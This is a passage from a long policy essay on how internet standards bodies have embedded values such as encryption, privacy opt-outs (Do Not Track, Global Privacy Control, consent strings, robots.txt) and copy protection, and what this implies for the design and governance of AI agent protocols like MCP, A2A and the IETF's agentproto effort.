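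In ETSI's design, the server's certificate carries a notice that a third party may be able to read the session. However, ETSI did not define what a browser should do when it receives the notice, and an annex described a version without the notice for "essential cases".

The IETF's security directors objected most strongly to the name of ETSI's TLS 1.3 variant, as they had to an earlier ETSI project in 2017. IETF (2018) argued that a server with a fixed key broke the assumptions of TLS 1.3 and made the variant a different protocol. ETSI changed the name but kept the design, which it published as "Enterprise Transport Security" in *CYBER; Middlebox Security Protocol; Part 3* (2019).

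The security directors also acknowledged that an unmodified TLS 1.3 client can connect to one of these servers. A browser that supports only TLS 1.3 can refuse a server that requires RSA key exchange, because the two have to agree on a method. But a server that reuses its "temporary" key sends messages that look normal, and a browser that ignores the notice would have to compare several connections to detect the reuse. The IETF's position held where the other endpoint could check compliance but was easy to evade elsewhere, and MCP's rules on consent screens are just as easy to evade.

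TLS 1.3 has almost entirely replaced TLS 1.2 on the public web. *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (TechnologyChecker, 2026), which draws on data from the network company Cloudflare, put TLS 1.2 at 2.68% of human traffic in mid-2026. That figure doesn't cover the internal networks that the banks were worried about. *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in (D)TLS 1.2* (Aviram, 2025), a draft from the working group, would retire RSA key exchange in TLS 1.2 too.

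### How the web became encrypted

The share of web traffic that is encrypted rose greatly after 2014, but no single measure covers the whole period. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2014) reported early figures from a Google engineer. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) used Google's later transparency report, and Slashdot's *Firefox Users Reach HTTPS Encryption Milestone* reported figures from Mozilla, which makes Firefox.

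| Period | What the source counted | Share encrypted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2012 | Page visits in Chrome | About 27% | Search Engine Roundtable |
| Late 2014 | Page visits in Chrome | About 58% | Search Engine Roundtable |
| 2015 | Page visits in Chrome, transparency report | 30–45% | Thompson and colleagues |
| December 2015 | Page views in Firefox | 40% | Slashdot |
| Around 2020 | Page visits in Chrome, transparency report | 95–99% | Thompson and colleagues |
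| July–September 2026 | Requests by people on Cloudflare's network | 98.86% | TechnologyChecker |
| July–September 2026 | Automated requests on Cloudflare's network | 88.26% | TechnologyChecker |

The Chrome figures for 2014 and 2015 don't match, probably because Google counted page visits differently, so the apparent fall between them is not real. Counting websites instead of traffic gives a lower result, about 90% in 2026, because an abandoned site counts as much as a busy one.

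RFC 7258 can't explain the early growth in encrypted browsing. Encrypted visits in Chrome roughly doubled between late 2012 and late 2014, and the IETF published the document only about six months before that period ended. Google, Twitter and Facebook had been moving to HTTPS since around 2008, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of HTTPS adoption*. But only 13% of the top 300,000 sites supported it in 2014, so further growth depended on smaller sites.

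Cost was one obstacle for website owners. Certificates could cost hundreds of dollars a year until the nonprofit Let's Encrypt began issuing them free in September 2015. Its parent organisation, ISRG (2025), reports that the encrypted share of Firefox connections worldwide rose from below 30% to around 80% over about five years. ISRG gives its own service much of the credit, but independent evidence also suggests that cost and convenience mattered. Mirian and colleagues found valid HTTPS on 80.6% of the less popular sites that used Cloudflare, which switched it on automatically and free, compared with 23.8% at GoDaddy, which charged for it on most of its services. Free software that simplified installation for owners running their own servers made almost no measurable difference.

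These are correlations, and site owners who care about security may choose different hosting companies. Still, an automatic setting protects people who never think about encryption. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, credited a sizeable part of the growth to large hosting companies that made HTTPS the default, including WordPress.com, Shopify and Squarespace (quoted in Price 2016, *EFF*).

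Browser warnings probably helped too. Chrome and Firefox began marking unencrypted pages as "not secure", which embarrassed site owners. TechnologyChecker suggests that automated traffic lags behind human traffic in using encryption because scripts don't get browser warnings, although old scripts that nobody maintains would lag anyway. Google also announced in 2014 that it would favour encrypted sites in search results. It announced its plans for warnings at around the same time, so the separate effects are hard to estimate.

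The effect of the Snowden disclosures is even harder to isolate, because they influenced both the IETF and the companies that deployed encryption. In the essays by Farrell and colleagues, Farzaneh Badii warns that the disclosures' effect on human rights is very difficult to measure. Stephen Farrell connects the disclosures more clearly to later protocol work, such as encrypting more of TLS's opening messages and the lookups that turn domain names into addresses.

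The best-supported explanation for encryption's spread among small sites is that companies made it free and automatic. The IETF had a sound protocol ready for them and kept improving it. RFC 7258 gave IETF working groups a reason to do that work, but site owners in 2016 probably didn't switch to encryption because of it.

### What agent protocols have in common with encryption

A browser and a website can encrypt their connection without help from the networks in between. Login checks and approval screens also work without help from intermediaries, but spending limits work only if every agent in the chain passes them on.

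Encryption also protects two parties who both want to exclude outsiders. In RFC 2804, the IETF defined a "party" to include equipment acting on behalf of a person, so it did not need to ask whether the equipment was loyal. With agents, that question is unavoidable. Encrypting the connection to the hotel does not protect a traveller whose agent runs on a disloyal host.

Large companies wanted encryption and paid for it. Mozilla, Cisco and Akamai were among the first sponsors of Let's Encrypt, and Google used its browser and search engine to push site owners to adopt encryption. Most email between servers was unencrypted in 2013, but Farrell reports that large mail services and software developers have since brought the encrypted share above 90%.

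Farrell also writes that internet engineers have not treated advertising companies' data collection as an attack, a case where the same companies had less to gain. RFC 7258 doesn't limit pervasive monitoring to governments, and Farrell thinks the data collection of many advertising companies qualifies. One reason is that protocols can't stop companies from sharing data behind their own servers. Farrell also thinks engineers are less annoyed by the legal but "hugely privacy-invasive activities" of their major employers.

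The makers of AI hosts are likely to support strong logins and protection for passwords, because a stolen credential harms them as well as their users. They have less reason to support a compulsory prompt that loses them bookings. Payment providers might push for such a prompt if they have to cover disputed charges, much as browser makers pushed website owners.

The IETF also won agreement by arguing from security, which let people with different moral views support the same design. That argument would work for a confirmation step that stops a hijacked agent from emptying an account. It works less well against a hotel that ticks the travel insurance box in advance, because that involves no security breach. A rule that every agent must name its principal could conflict with RFC 7258, because it would put more personal data into messages that others might monitor.

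## Web signals that relied on the recipient to comply

The user sees an error instead of the page if a browser and a server can't agree on encryption. But when a browser asks a site not to track its user, the page loads whether or not the site complies, and the browser can't tell if it did. Many of the values people want in agent protocols would work like the request not to track. For example, the traveller's agent could ask the Vienna hotel group to delete the passport number after checkout, but the booking would go through even if the hotel group never deleted it.

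Engineers have been adding signals like this to the web since the 1990s. Recipients could ignore or misuse all of them, but their legal backing varied widely.

### P3P

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which the W3C published in 2002, let websites describe their privacy practices in a format that browsers could read. A site could post a full policy as a file and send a compact policy, a string of short codes, with each cookie. The code TEL, for instance, meant that the site used data for telemarketing. Versions 6 to 8 of Internet Explorer filtered cookies by these codes. By default, the browser rejected a cookie from a third party, such as an advertising network, if the cookie came without a compact policy or if the codes indicated that the third party collected identifiable data without giving the user a choice.

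Sites therefore had a reason to send a compact policy, but not to make it accurate. For *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176. They counted only errors that a program could detect, such as codes that didn't exist or that contradicted each other. Amazon's entire policy was the invented code AMZN, and Facebook's in 2009 had been HONK. Internet Explorer ignored codes it didn't recognise and didn't check for the required ones, so it let through cookies from 98% of the sites with faulty policies.

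Many site administrators had copied their policy from elsewhere. Leon and colleagues found 2,756 copies of an invalid policy that Microsoft's support site had recommended as a workaround for a problem with Internet Explorer. They found 4,360 copies of another policy, which came from a blog post on getting past the filter. It contained no detectable errors, but when they checked 30 of the sites using it by hand, half had no written privacy policy, and none of the written policies they found properly matched the codes.

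P3P had some legal force. In 2002 regulators from several countries agreed that consumers could rely on a P3P policy as a statement by the company. Cranor (2002) had already warned that a proposed trick, adding a code that meant roughly "just kidding", violated the specification and might count as deception under US law. But by 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission had brought no cases over a machine-readable policy.

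Leon and colleagues thought that sites would have corrected their errors if Internet Explorer had rejected faulty policies, although some might have switched to errors that are harder to detect. A2A's Agent Cards, like these policies, are written by the companies they describe. A gateway that checks only whether a request names the right extension has the same weakness as Internet Explorer's filter.

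### Do Not Track

Do Not Track relied on websites to act on a signal from the browser. The browser added a header, `DNT: 1`, to its requests to show that the user didn't want to be tracked. Browser makers adopted it quickly. Internet Explorer and Safari supported it by April 2011 and Chrome by November 2012, according to LWN.

The W3C formed a working group in September 2011 to define the header and decide what a site should do on receiving it. The second task was harder, because many advertisers were willing to stop targeting advertisements but wanted to keep collecting data, while privacy advocates wanted the collection to stop. The group put its eventual answer in a separate document, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019). It set out practices "to which a server may claim adherence", so a site that made no such claim could ignore the header without breaking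 any promise.

The group also argued about whose preference the header expressed. In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send it by default. Advertisers objected that the header would then reflect Microsoft's choice rather than the user's, and the Digital Advertising Alliance, a US industry body, said its members didn't have to honour it. Roy Fielding, an editor of the specification, wrote a patch that made the widely used Apache web server ignore the header when it came from that browser. Microsoft dropped the default in 2015. The objection suited the advertisers, but it had some merit, because sites received the same `DNT: 1` whether the user had chosen the setting or the browser had applied it by default.

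The Digital Advertising Alliance left the W3C working group in 2013. By 2018 all the major browsers could send the Do Not Track header, and the group was discussing how to connect it to European data protection law, an idea set out in W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). The W3C closed the group in January 2019. The group's final note, W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, gave insufficient deployment and a lack of planned support as the reasons. Apple removed the setting from Safari a month after the closure. University of Oxford (2020) points out that the setting had become one of the details sites could combine to recognise a particular browser.

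No US law required websites to obey Do Not Track. A 2013 California law only made them disclose how they responded to it, so a site could comply by saying that it ignored the signal. Europe's general privacy law eventually gave the signal some force in 2023, when hardly anyone still relied on it. A Berlin court ruled that year that LinkedIn could not tell visitors it would disregard Do Not Track.

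### Global Privacy Control

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is technically almost the same. The browser adds the header `Sec-GPC: 1`, and scripts on the page can read the setting. W3C's *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (2025) defines the signal as a request not to sell or share someone's personal information with third parties, and describes it as designed to work with laws that make such requests enforceable.

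California required businesses to honor opt-out signals before GPC was developed. *Opt-out Preference Signals (OOPS) Rulemaking Recommendations* (Kim and Grenda, 2026), a presentation to the board of the state's privacy agency, dates the first rules on these signals to August 2020 and the development of GPC to that October. The attorney general confirmed in January 2021 that GPC satisfied the rules. The GPC engineers avoided the argument that had consumed the Do Not Track group because the California Consumer Privacy Act already defined selling and sharing and specified which businesses had to stop when asked, broadly those that are large or trade heavily in personal data.

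Enforcement began in August 2022, when the California Attorney General announced a $1.2 million settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora. The state alleged that Sephora hadn't told customers it was selling their data and had ignored opt-outs sent through GPC. California, Colorado and Connecticut began jointly investigating other businesses in September 2025. Disney later settled for $2.75 million. According to JD Supra's *California Attorney General Announces Largest CCPA Settlement*, the state alleged that Disney applied a GPC opt-out only to the service and device that sent it, even when the customer was logged in to an account that covered several.

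In the latest case, in November 2026, California's privacy agency fined Polaris, which makes off-road vehicles, $910,986. Some trackers on its site ignored GPC, and some of those also directed the visitor's browser to an advertising company that passed it on to others, so one ignored signal could expose a visitor to several companies. According to *CalPrivacy’s Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026), the agency counted at least five violations for each affected visit. In one test, clicking the site's "Decline All" button sent data to Meta. Polaris neither admitted nor denied most of these findings.

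A California law, AB 566, will also require browser makers to offer an opt-out signal from 1 January 2027. A browser maker that complies isn't liable if a website ignores the signal. In August 2026 the state's privacy agency voted to begin writing rules that would name GPC (Alston & Bird (2026)). At least four other US states require businesses to honour GPC, and some counts put the total at twelve.

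The W3C has been slower, and GPC is still a Working Draft, an early stage before a Recommendation. In October 2026 the W3C's architecture group finished its review of the draft and marked it "satisfied, but with concerns". The main concern was that other countries might not adopt GPC because it is tied so closely to US law and has no built-in way to be extended. When one reviewer asked how GPC differed from Do Not Track, another answered that GPC had a law directly attached to it, according to W3C's *WG New Spec* (2026).

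### How an opt-out gets lost

The law has been more successful at generating opt-outs and declarations of compliance than at getting websites to comply. GPC's developers told the W3C's reviewers that more than 385,000 websites had declared their compliance by August 2026, and that Amazon received about 349.5 million advertising opt-outs in 2025, most of them from visits with GPC switched on.

On many websites, an opt-out has to pass through several hands:

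1. The browser sends `Sec-GPC: 1`.
2. The site's consent software detects the header and updates a consent string, a short code that advertisers' scripts can read. In the older US format, `1YNN` becomes `1YYN`, and the third character records the opt-out.
3. Advertisers' scripts on the page read the string and include it when they send data to their own servers.
4. The advertisers stop selling or sharing the data, or use it only as the site's contractors, which the law allows.

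Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, tested these steps by visiting 7,896 popular sites from California internet addresses in late 2025. When they received GPC, 46.6% of sites with the older string set it to opted out, as did 47.2% of sites with a newer format. Scripts from 176 advertisers read a privacy signal at least once, but fewer than a third of those advertisers read any given signal consistently. Consent strings never reached 82.7% of advertisers. Opting out reduced the number of tracking pixels (invisible images that report a visit) on most sites, but on 29–38% of sites the number stayed the same or rose.

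Some of the remaining trackers may be legal, because a private contract may limit what the advertiser does with the data. But such contracts don't easily explain the losses in the middle of the chain, which match earlier findings. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, found that 44% of the sites they could test complied in December 2023 and 45% in April 2024. They could test only about a third of the sites that showed signs of selling data, because the others had none of the four consent records they looked for.

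The share of sites with the newer string that set it correctly rose from 15% in April 2024 to 47% in 2025, though the samples differ. In an April 2026 audit quoted by CalMatters (2026), the privacy company webXray warned of possible "industrial-scale noncompliance" and estimated that fining every offending site could bring in billions of dollars. Fines so far have been in the low millions at most, so a company that profits from selling data might reasonably decide to risk one.

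### Robots.txt and AI Preferences

Website owners also send signals, often to AI companies. A robots.txt file lists the parts of a site that crawlers, programs that fetch pages automatically, should not visit. Martijn Koster proposed the file in 1994, and the IETF standardised it in 2022 as RFC 9309, which states that the rules are "not a form of access authorization". A crawler that ignores the file can still fetch the listed pages unless the site blocks it another way.

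Search engines mostly respected these files for decades, though no law required it, because they needed access to sites and sent them visitors in return. A crawler that collects text to train an AI model, or to answer a question without sending the reader to the site, offers the site much less in exchange.

Researchers at Duke University tested compliance in 2025 by changing the robots.txt instructions on university websites and observing 130 bots that openly identified themselves. The bots complied less as the instructions became stricter, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. The experiment covered one institution for 40 days, so it can't establish an overall compliance rate, and AI companies may have changed their crawlers since.

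The IETF's AI Preferences group is defining a vocabulary that lets publishers do more than tell crawlers to keep out, and a way to attach their preferences to web pages or robots.txt files. A news site, for example, might welcome search engines but refuse to let anyone train a model on its articles. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, stresses that the work doesn't include enforcement, verifying crawlers' identities, or finding out whether an AI system respected a preference. A separate IETF group, Web Bot Auth, is working on a way to identify bots cryptographically.

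Even without enforcement, the group has struggled to agree on the vocabulary. In 2025 it split over a broad category for AI uses of content, first called "ai-inference" and then "ai-use", and Open Future (2026) describes the two positions as irreconcilable. The group then failed to reach consensus on a final text. According to the March minutes (IETF, 2026), Mark Nottingham, one of the chairs, reported that the group had removed many of the contentious terms but made little progress between meetings.

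The group had already postponed its deadline from August 2025 to August 2026, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, and it missed the new one too. The August draft of the vocabulary carried a notice that its contents did not reflect consensus "either in whole or part". Another draft, Keller and Thomson's *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (2026), followed in September. The companion document on attaching preferences to web content had expired by July.

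This effort uncomfortably resembles Do Not Track because engineers are again trying to settle what the recipient of a signal should do, in a group that includes both senders and recipients, and no statute has settled the question.

### Europe's consent strings

In Europe the advertising industry designed its own signal, the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF), which the trade association IAB Europe runs. When a visitor answers a cookie banner, consent software encodes the choices in a string that advertisers read to find out what they may do. The industry had no reason to boycott this standard because it needed visitors' consent.

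But the string could be wrong from the start. Aziz and Wilson cite studies in which consent software recorded a "yes" before visitors had chosen or after they had withdrawn consent. Two other studies found that, on more than 70% of the sites sampled, advertisers ignored opt-outs by claiming a "legitimate interest" in the data, a separate legal basis from consent. Version 2.2 of the framework closed that loophole.

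In February 2022 the Belgian Data Protection Authority ruled that the consent people gave through the TCF was invalid, partly because the banners described the uses of their data too vaguely for people to understand. It fined IAB Europe 250,000 euros. A consent string could be correctly formatted and pass through every computer in the chain even though the consent it recorded was legally invalid.

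IAB Europe appealed, arguing that it had published a standard and was not responsible for the data. The Brussels court referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in March 2024 that a consent string is personal data if someone can link it to an identifier such as an IP address. It also held that an organisation that sets binding rules for these strings can share legal responsibility for them with its members. That responsibility does not automatically extend to what advertisers do with the data afterwards.

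In May 2025 the Brussels court annulled the Belgian decision on procedural grounds but decided the case itself. It held IAB Europe jointly responsible for the consent strings, but not for the advertising auctions that used them, and upheld the fine. The ruling concerned an earlier version of the framework, but it is probably still relevant to anyone who plans to publish a consent format for agents with compulsory rules for its use, especially if they also intend to police those rules, as IAB Europe did.

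### How much the law explains

| Signal | What was sent | Who had to act | Adoption | Legal force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3P | A site's description of its own practices | The site, by telling the truth; the browser, by filtering | About 10% of sites tested in 2003 | Laws against deception, which US regulators had not used by 2010 | Errors in a third of compact policies |
| Do Not Track | A user's request | Websites and advertisers | All major browsers, few recipients | Almost none in the US | W3C closed the group in 2019 |
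| Global Privacy Control | A user's request | Businesses covered by state law | 385,000 sites declare compliance | Binding in California and several other states | Just under half of testable sites comply |
| Robots.txt | A site's request | Crawlers | Long-standing among search engines | The standard itself grants none | Mixed, and poor among some AI crawlers |
| TCF | A record of consent | Sites, consent software and advertisers | 6–12% of sites in earlier studies | EU data protection law | Regulator found the consent invalid |

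Do Not Track and GPC are the best comparison, because their headers are nearly identical and their recipients are largely the same industry. Do Not Track failed because too few recipients adopted it, while nearly half of the sites that researchers can test respond to GPC. The law is the most plausible reason for most of that difference, and probably also explains why vendors of consent software build GPC support into their products.

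Comparing GPC with Do Not Track isn't a clean experiment, though. GPC asks for less, since a site can keep collecting data for its own use, which some Do Not Track supporters wanted to stop. The request also has one statutory meaning in California, so companies can't each choose an interpretation that suits them. Engineers could perhaps have achieved some of this without a legislature, but the Do Not Track group's record over eight years is not encouraging.

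P3P shows that a law nobody enforces adds little. Enforcement is also easier when outsiders can detect a violation. A researcher or regulator can visit a website with GPC switched on and watch what the browser sends to advertisers, but can't see from outside whether a hotel has deleted a passport number from its database. GPC's compliance rate therefore probably overstates how often recipients would honor a deletion request between agents.

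Robots.txt is the main evidence that a signal can work without a law, and it worked while site owners and crawler operators both gained from cooperating. Some agent signals might work under the same condition. A hotel that wants repeat bookings has a reason to respect a request for a quiet room, but much less reason to respect a request not to sell the guest's details.

### What follows for agents that send or receive signals

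An agent can fail to pass on an opt-out that its principal has already made. Suppose the traveller has switched on GPC in a browser, then asks an agent to look at Vienna hotels. If the agent fetches the pages through its own software without sending the GPC header, the hotels receive no opt-out. AB 566 may not help, because it defines a browser as an interactive application that consumers use to find, access and navigate websites (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 566*). That might cover an AI-powered browser but not an agent running on a company's server. Kim and Grenda list "AI handling of GPC" among the topics that people raised with the California agency, so the agency is at least aware of the question.

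The argument over Internet Explorer 10 could also recur. An agent might infer from a conversation that the traveller cares about privacy and send an opt-out that the traveller never asked for. The hotel could then claim, as advertisers did in 2012, that the signal reflects the software maker's preference. A host could better rebut that claim if it asked the traveller once, recorded the answer and based the signal on it.

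Like a spending limit, an opt-out must be passed along with the job from one agent to the next. Most advertisers in Aziz and Wilson's study never received a consent string. An A2A extension could require each agent that activates it to pass on the opt-out and return an acknowledgement naming every recipient. An agent could return a false acknowledgement, but a regulator could then treat it as a false claim.

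Agents receive signals as well as send them. RFC 9309 is written for crawlers, and it isn't clear whether an agent that opens one hotel page at a traveller's request is a crawler or an unusual kind of browser. Host makers will be tempted to choose whichever answer gets them the page. A standard could at least remove the ambiguity by stating which preferences apply when an agent fetches a page for one person, and whether the host or the principal has to respect them.

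A field requesting deletion of the passport number would be most useful where data protection law already limits how long the hotel may keep it. The request would give the hotel's software a clear instruction and leave the traveller with evidence for a complaint. Elsewhere, it would mainly help with hotels already willing to delete the number.

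## Who has the standing to write values into a standard

An elected attorney general first required California businesses to honour opt-out signals like Global Privacy Control, and in 2020 the state's voters passed a ballot measure that wrote such signals into law. The people who write MCP, A2A or an RFC are not elected, so if one of those documents required every agent to ask before paying, a company that disliked the rule could fairly ask who gave them the right to impose it. The W3C's most bitter dispute over this question was about copy-protected video.

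### Encrypted Media Extensions

Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) is a browser interface for playing video that only licensed software can decrypt. Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed it to the W3C in 2012, when film services still relied on plug-ins. It works like this:

1. The browser finds that a video is encrypted and tells the page's script.
2. The script asks for a decryption module, usually a proprietary component inside the browser, and the module produces a licence request.
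3. The script forwards the request to the film service, which checks the subscription and returns a licence.
4. The script passes the licence to the module, which decrypts the video.

The W3C standardised the exchange between the page and the module. It left the modules to their makers, except for a very basic system that every browser has to support.

The main objection was legal. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids bypassing a technical lock on a copyrighted work, even for a purpose that copyright law would otherwise allow. The act has an exemption for security testing, but many researchers thought it too narrow to rely on. Someone who found a dangerous flaw in a module installed in hundreds of millions of browsers could be sued for explaining it.

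Critics also worried about accessibility. Software that adds captions automatically, shifts colours for a colour-blind viewer or warns of flashing images needs access to the decrypted video, which the module blocks. The W3C answered that EME works with the captions and audio descriptions a film service supplies. That is true, but these only help viewers whose needs the service has anticipated.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had joined the W3C in 2013 and opposed EME as a member. It later proposed a compromise, a covenant under which W3C members would use anti-circumvention law only alongside another legal claim, such as copyright infringement. Studios would still have been able to sue pirates, but not researchers whose only offence was bypassing the copy protection. The members reached no consensus on the covenant, and the W3C's leadership did not make it a condition of publishing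 EME.

Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor and then the W3C's director, approved EME without it in July 2017. The EFF appealed, and its appeal was the first in the W3C's history to go to a vote of the members. 108 members supported publication, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. The W3C published EME as a Recommendation on 18 September 2017, and the EFF resigned the same day.

The W3C followed its procedure, and a clear majority of the voters agreed with the result. But the voters were member organisations, and most people who watch films in a browser have never belonged to one. A member that had been speaking for those people left the W3C because of the vote.

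### Building what vendors would build anyway

Berners-Lee defended EME in a February 2017 essay, arguing that if the W3C declined to recommend it, browser makers would build it elsewhere or film services would move their customers to separate apps. The factual part of his argument was sound, since all the major browsers already supported some version of EME and a refusal would not have removed it.

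It doesn't follow that approval was neutral. The W3C gave the vendors a stable specification, patent commitments from other members and its good name. The vendors presumably valued these things, since they spent five years getting them. Besides appealing to inevitability, Berners-Lee argued that viewers were safer with a module confined inside a browser than with an app that could collect more about them. He may well be right, but that is a judgement about which arrangement treats people better, and a neutral body would avoid such judgements.

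The W3C could also have taken a middle course between approving EME as it stood and refusing it, by adopting the EFF's covenant limiting when members could sue. The W3C already set such limits, though one could object that a standards body has no business doing so. Its 2004 patent policy obliges companies that work on a specification to license their essential patents without charge, and the EFF had modelled the covenant on that policy.

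The better defence of the W3C is practical. If it had made the covenant compulsory, the browser makers and Netflix might have left and finished EME elsewhere, as the banks' allies later did with TLS at ETSI, and the covenant would have protected nobody. The W3C never demanded it, so there is no way to know whether they would have left. The IETF had accepted a similar risk when it refused to standardise wiretapping in RFC 2804.

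A covenant of this kind might be more useful for agents than it would have been for video. MCP has binding rules about what a host shows its user, but servers can't check whether a host follows them. Someone outside the company has to reverse-engineer the host or feed it false bookings, and the host's terms of service may forbid both. The foundation that houses MCP could ask host makers to promise not to sue people who do this in good faith. The promise would not cover how often an agent should ask permission, so a company could sign it whatever it thought about consent rules.

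### What the room in Vienna wanted

The IETF's agent work began with too many proposals, so in March 2026 it held a session called catalist to sort through them. The session was for coordination only and was never meant to form a group, according to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*. The agenda in the IETF's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (CATALIST)* gave at least six efforts ten minutes each. About 100 people, most of them remote, joined a side meeting on agent security that week. *Minutes for IETF 125 AI Agent Security Side Meeting* lists the lack of fine-grained access control among the gaps they identified.

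The July session in Vienna, called agentproto, was supposed to decide whether to set up a working group. Its organisers had expected 200 people, and the IETF attendance list has 368. The chairs asked for shows of hands on eight questions:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
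| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a group form, with a charter based on this draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

These figures come from draft IETF minutes, which one of the chairs compiled with an AI agent from the note-takers' record, the chat and the slides. The minutes list speakers' names and affiliations as provisional. A show of hands at the IETF isn't binding, because the chairs still have to confirm consensus on the mailing list.

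Three-quarters of the people with an opinion wanted a group, and about the same share thought its scope was wrong. People could object to the scope because they wanted it larger or smaller, so the second result doesn't amount to a call for more safety rules. Stephen Farrell and Brian Trammell wanted a smaller scope. Arnaud Taddei wanted to concentrate on voice and video and drop the framework document, which was supposed to show how the protocols fit together. Pamela Dingle thought revocation might be missing, because a session is easy to start but hard to revoke, especially if the agent has gone.

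The last row of the table may matter most for a body that can't compel anyone. More than three times as many people offered to write or review drafts as offered to implement the result. However, the chairs added the implementation question during the session, and far fewer people answered it.

### What the draft charter left out

Altanai Bisht complained in Vienna that the charter put "AI agent behavioral security" out of scope. The charter text, reproduced in IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026), is less absolute. It excludes preventing a model from hallucinating, but the same sentence keeps "protocol-level user confirmation" in scope as a way to limit the damage. It also excludes standards for how agents behave, decide or plan, and the design of the screens people see.

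Elsewhere, the charter calls for a framework document that provides a way to request confirmation before an agent acts and describes what confirmation and evidence an agent's operations require. It also calls for agents to have identities separate from their users', so that a company can revoke an agent's access, give it only some of the user's permissions and tell its actions apart from the user's in an audit. In the Vienna example, the group could define how the hotel group's agent asks for approval of a 95-euro deposit and how the answer is recorded. It could not say how the host should word the question, or that a well-behaved agent would look for a cheaper room first.

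That line is sensible, because engineers can specify and test a message much more easily than good judgement. It also answers part of Bisht's objection. The audit signals Bisht asked for are harder to place, because they might count as evidence or as behavioural security, depending on who reads the charter.

A bigger difficulty is that agentproto planned to leave the most disputed matters to other groups. Extensions for authorisation would go to the OAuth group and those for agent identity to the WIMSE group. Agentproto could ask those groups for changes but not direct them. Suresh Krishnan, who edited the request for the session, expected OAuth to handle what an agent is allowed to do and how agents communicate policy. In the chat, Kathleen Moriarty said that people had found OAuth a poor fit for this.

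Naveed Ihsanullah then pointed to a gap the groups might leave. Sessions end and credentials expire, so an audit is useful only if it can still identify who was responsible for the agent. OAuth and WIMSE deal with credentials for running software, and Ihsanullah asked whether anyone would take on lasting ownership. Thomas Hardjono had asked a similar question about legal liability and said the American Bar Association was interested. Each group can give a good reason for leaving the question to another, so the traveller disputing a charge six months later may find that none of them answered it.

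The responsible area director promised a new mailing list, where the chairs were to reopen the scope. When the session took place, IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* still described the group as "Not chartered yet". It was unclear from the July results whether the group would have a charter by the IETF's next meeting, in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November 2026, or whether the rewritten scope would still exclude behavioural security.

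### Who controls MCP and A2A

The protocols that developers use belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, where standing depends partly on money. Members join at platinum, gold or silver level. The platinum members at its launch in December 2025 were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In Linux Foundation projects of this type, each top-level member usually appoints a director to the governing board, while the lower levels share a few elected seats.

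The foundation also has a technical committee, and by late October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* listed ten projects. Paying the platinum fee does not give a member the right to write any part of MCP, though, because a smaller group of maintainers writes it. Under MCP's governance rules, maintainers are appointed as individuals rather than as delegates of their employers, and the lead maintainers can veto the others' decisions. Both lead maintainers worked at Anthropic when MCP joined the foundation.

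According to PyTorchKR's *[A2A 알아보기 1편] A2A 프로토콜* (2026), an introduction on a Korean developers' forum, A2A's steering committee consists of representatives of Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google, IBM Research, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. These companies all sell cloud services, networks or business software. Hotels, banks and consumer groups have no seat, though anyone can comment on a proposal.

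When A2A moved to the foundation in August, A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) said that "neutral governance" would let the community shape the roadmap and protect the standard from "single-vendor constraints". Having eight rivals on one committee probably stops Google from designing A2A to favour its own products. It gives a traveller less protection, because the eight can easily share an interest that the traveller does not. All of them would rather sell agents that finish the job than agents that keep stopping to ask, and that preference can shape a default without any of them conspiring.

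The IETF is open to more people, but its position is weaker. According to the IETF post that introduced its agent work, a standard from many parties usually reaches further than one from a single vendor. MCP is a counterexample, because it had spread to thousands of servers before Anthropic gave it away. In Vienna, Santosh Pallagatti asked why the MCP and A2A communities, which already handle sessions at scale, would rebuild on an IETF layer. The minutes record no answer. The one sign of cooperation was that somebody from MCP proposed a change to the draft charter.

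### What public bodies can add

Governments have the mandate that engineers lack, and several have begun work on agents or on AI standards more generally. They use that mandate in very different ways.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It supports industry-led standards, encourages open-source protocols and does research on agent security and identity. NIST can't force private companies to follow its guidance, though government purchasing rules or regulators often make that guidance compulsory later. The initiative mostly leaves decisions about values to companies.

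Europe goes furthest in tying standards to law. Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard here is one that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's official journal. The legislature sets the aim, and a technical committee works out the details. In 2022 the EU changed its rules so that delegates from national standards bodies make the key decisions on standards the Commission requests. Before then, companies could vote on those decisions directly at ETSI, and companies with higher revenue had more votes.

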